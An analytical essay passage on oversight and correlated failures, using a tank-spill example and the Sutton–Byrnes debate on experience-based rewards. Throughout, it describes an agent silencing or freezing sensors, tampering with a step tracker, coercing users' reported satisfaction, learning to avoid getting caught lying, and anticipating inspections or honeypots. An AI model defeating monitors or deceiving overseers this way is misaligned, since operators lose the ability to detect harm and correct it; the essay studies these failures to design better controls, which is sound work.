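Two measures can agree because they share a mistake. Campbell and Fiske describe an assessment in which people rated their own personalities, and staff and teammates rated them too. The staff and teammate ratings agreed most closely, possibly because the staff had access to the teammates' ratings when making their own.

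Suppose each of two sensors misses a spill 5% of the time. If their failures have separate causes, both miss it $0.05^2$ of the time, or 0.25%. But if they share a power supply that fails 4% of the time, and this accounts for most of their failures, both miss it about 4% of the time, or sixteen times as often. Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if the failures are *conditionally independent*, which means that

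$$P(\text{second silent} \mid \text{spill, first silent}) = P(\text{second silent} \mid \text{spill}).$$

Once we know there is a spill, learning that one sensor missed it doesn't change the chance that the other missed it too.

In *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science* (2026), the philosopher Robert Hudson doubts that arguments from agreement deserve their popularity. His main complaint is that conditional independence is too easy to satisfy. He argues that scientists could repeat a barely reliable experiment with trivial changes and accumulate support for its result without examining their methods. This seems too strong, since a second sensor on the same faulty power supply does not satisfy the condition. Hudson's more useful point is that similar procedures share features unrelated to the truth, and these features can produce the agreement.

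An agent that can act on every sensor is a shared cause of this kind. Suppose that in 2% of spills the agent has silenced all the sensors, and that otherwise each one fails separately 5% of the time. With $n$ sensors, the chance that a spill sets off none of them is

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.05^n.$$

That is 6.9% for one sensor, 2.2% for two and 2.01% for three. However many sensors the operators add, it never falls below 2%.

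The 2% may not stay fixed either. If a rule requires that no sensor raise an alarm, the only harmful plans it permits are those that defeat every sensor, and the easiest permitted plan may be one of these. Extra sensors are therefore most useful when the agent would need a separate and difficult action to defeat each one. For example, ten gauges that report through one computer give little protection against an agent that controls the computer.

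### Should agents learn from measured signals?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has long argued that an AI's knowledge should be checkable against experience. In *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), he proposes that an AI system can create and maintain knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself. If a system can't check the statements in its database, such as "birds have wings", people have to find and correct every error, which limits the database to what they can keep track of.

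In a note from the previous day, Sutton (2001) argues that a robot needs more than a visual chair detector to define a chair, because otherwise people would have to tell the robot when the detector was wrong. A robot that can try to sit and measure whether it succeeded can correct the detector itself. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that Sutton has since cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience.

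This is a much better policy than trusting one detector. An engineer could test the tank's gauge the same way, by pumping out some liquid and checking that the reading falls. However, Sutton's principle is about what the agent can verify, while a safety constraint depends on what the operators can verify. An agent that has frozen the gauge can confirm by experiment that the reading no longer responds to the level. Its own knowledge is then accurate, but the tank still looks half full to the operators.

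Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, apply a similar idea to goals. Developers often train AI systems on people's judgements of an answer before anyone has seen its consequences. Silver and Sutton argue this prevents a system from discovering strategies that the judges don't appreciate. They would use "grounded" rewards, which come from measured consequences such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels, or whether someone who ate a cake found it tasty. If a user wanted to get fitter, a neural network could combine their heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward, then adjust the combination based on how satisfied they were. They suggest this could correct an agent making too many paperclips, because people's concern would change its reward before it consumed the Earth's resources. They concede that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed.

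Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in this way but thinks the proposed rewards would be disastrous. An agent rewarded for the user's steps could attach the step tracker to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise on pain of death. The paint shaker tampers with the sensor, but forced exercise would leave every reading accurate while doing terrible harm that the tracker doesn't record. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent has a reason to force the user to report being satisfied. Byrnes adds that the network that adjusts the reward can't help if every combination available to it leads to dangerous behaviour.

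Byrnes gives examples of this danger but doesn't prove that every combination has it. Silver and Sutton can point out that people also set each other measurable goals and revise them when someone games the measure. Byrnes accepts that developers can correct today's agents by trial and error, and expects this to keep working for a while. Byrnes thinks it will stop working when an agent can anticipate the correction and plan around it. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people's feedback will stay beyond the agent's control, a condition the tank's gauge must also meet.

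### Does it matter what the agent wants?

Byrnes, in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), extends the objection to a much larger class of rewards. A reward is "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world, not on what the agent is thinking. Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught lying. Because no overseer catches every lie, training rewards not getting caught more consistently than it rewards honesty, and the agent eventually learns to avoid getting caught.

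This class is broader than observation-only rules because it includes rewards that depend on the true state of the world. But the argument assumes that the reward misses some misbehaviour, so it is strongest against rewards based on what overseers can see.

According to Byrnes, surprise inspections would not solve this problem because they wouldn't change what the agent wants. Similarly, a prisoner who has been harshly punished for each of several escape attempts will still leave if a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open. The failed attempts taught the prisoner which escapes don't work, not that escaping is bad. Byrnes recommends staged opportunities to misbehave, known as honeypots, only as a sanity check.

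That is a plausible account of training, but a constraint on predictions is meant to do less. Random soil samples can exclude draining even if the agent would prefer to drain. Byrnes explicitly leaves aside whether inspections could control an agent that wants to misbehave, but expects very powerful AIs to recognise a honeypot. In the tank example, that would mean foreseeing more than 98% of the inspector's visits. Whether an agent can do that depends partly on the agent and partly on how the inspector chooses the days.

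Byrnes would prefer rewards that depend partly on the agent's thoughts. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of a person who dislikes spiders. The person feels bad when they believe a spider is nearby, even if they can't see it, so closing their eyes doesn't solve the problem. A similar penalty for the tank's agent would depend on its belief that the tank is spilling, and freezing the gauge would not remove that belief. But someone would have to locate the belief inside the agent and read it correctly, and hidden-state constraints already face the same difficulty. Byrnes doesn't claim to have a working design.

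### Using both kinds of constraint

The value of being able to check a rule depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If spills are small and easy to clean up, operators can learn from the first few and improve the rule, so a rule they can check every day is probably the better choice. But if a single leak would poison the groundwater for decades, learning from leaks would do too much damage, so a rule that mentions groundwater is worth having even if the model behind it is uncertain.

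Designers can also use both kinds of rule, as US law already did for cars. It limited measured emissions and also banned "defeat devices", roughly meaning hidden features that make the emission controls less effective in normal driving. The Volkswagens met the limit in the laboratory but violated the ban, and the road measurements gave regulators evidence of the violation.

In the tank example, a plan passes only if it meets two limits. The observation limit allows alarms on at most 5% of days and a predicted chance of at most 5% of a dirty soil sample over 60 days, with random visits as before. The harm limit allows a predicted probability of at most 5% of a spill or contamination. We again assume that the agent models the level and the gauge correctly, that a frozen gauge leads to a spill on the factory floor, and that the agent cannot foresee any visit.

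| The agent's model of the soil | Plans within the limit on observations | Plans within the limit on harm | Plans within both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the correct label | Repair, freeze | Repair | Repair |
| Correct, but with "clean" and "contaminated" swapped | Repair, freeze | Drain | None |
| Wrongly shows the drain leading to a basin | Repair, freeze, drain | Repair, drain | Repair, drain |

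The limit on harm rules out freezing the gauge, which wouldn't show up in the soil samples. When the labels are swapped, the limit on observations rules out draining, because the agent still predicts dirty samples even though it labels the soil "clean". No plan satisfies both limits, so the agent must ask the engineers for help, and the conflict between the limits gives them a good reason to check the labels. This caution has a drawback, because the tank may spill while they check.

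Neither limit excludes draining if the model wrongly shows the drain leading to a basin. The agent then predicts clean samples and no contamination. Because both limits depend on the same model, their agreement is weak evidence that draining is safe. A dirty sample would eventually contradict the model, but only after liquid had reached the soil. The engineers could have a second team build a separate model for the limit on harm, but if both teams used the same incorrect drawing of the plant, their models would share the mistake. Pouring dyed water down the drain to see where it comes out would be more useful.
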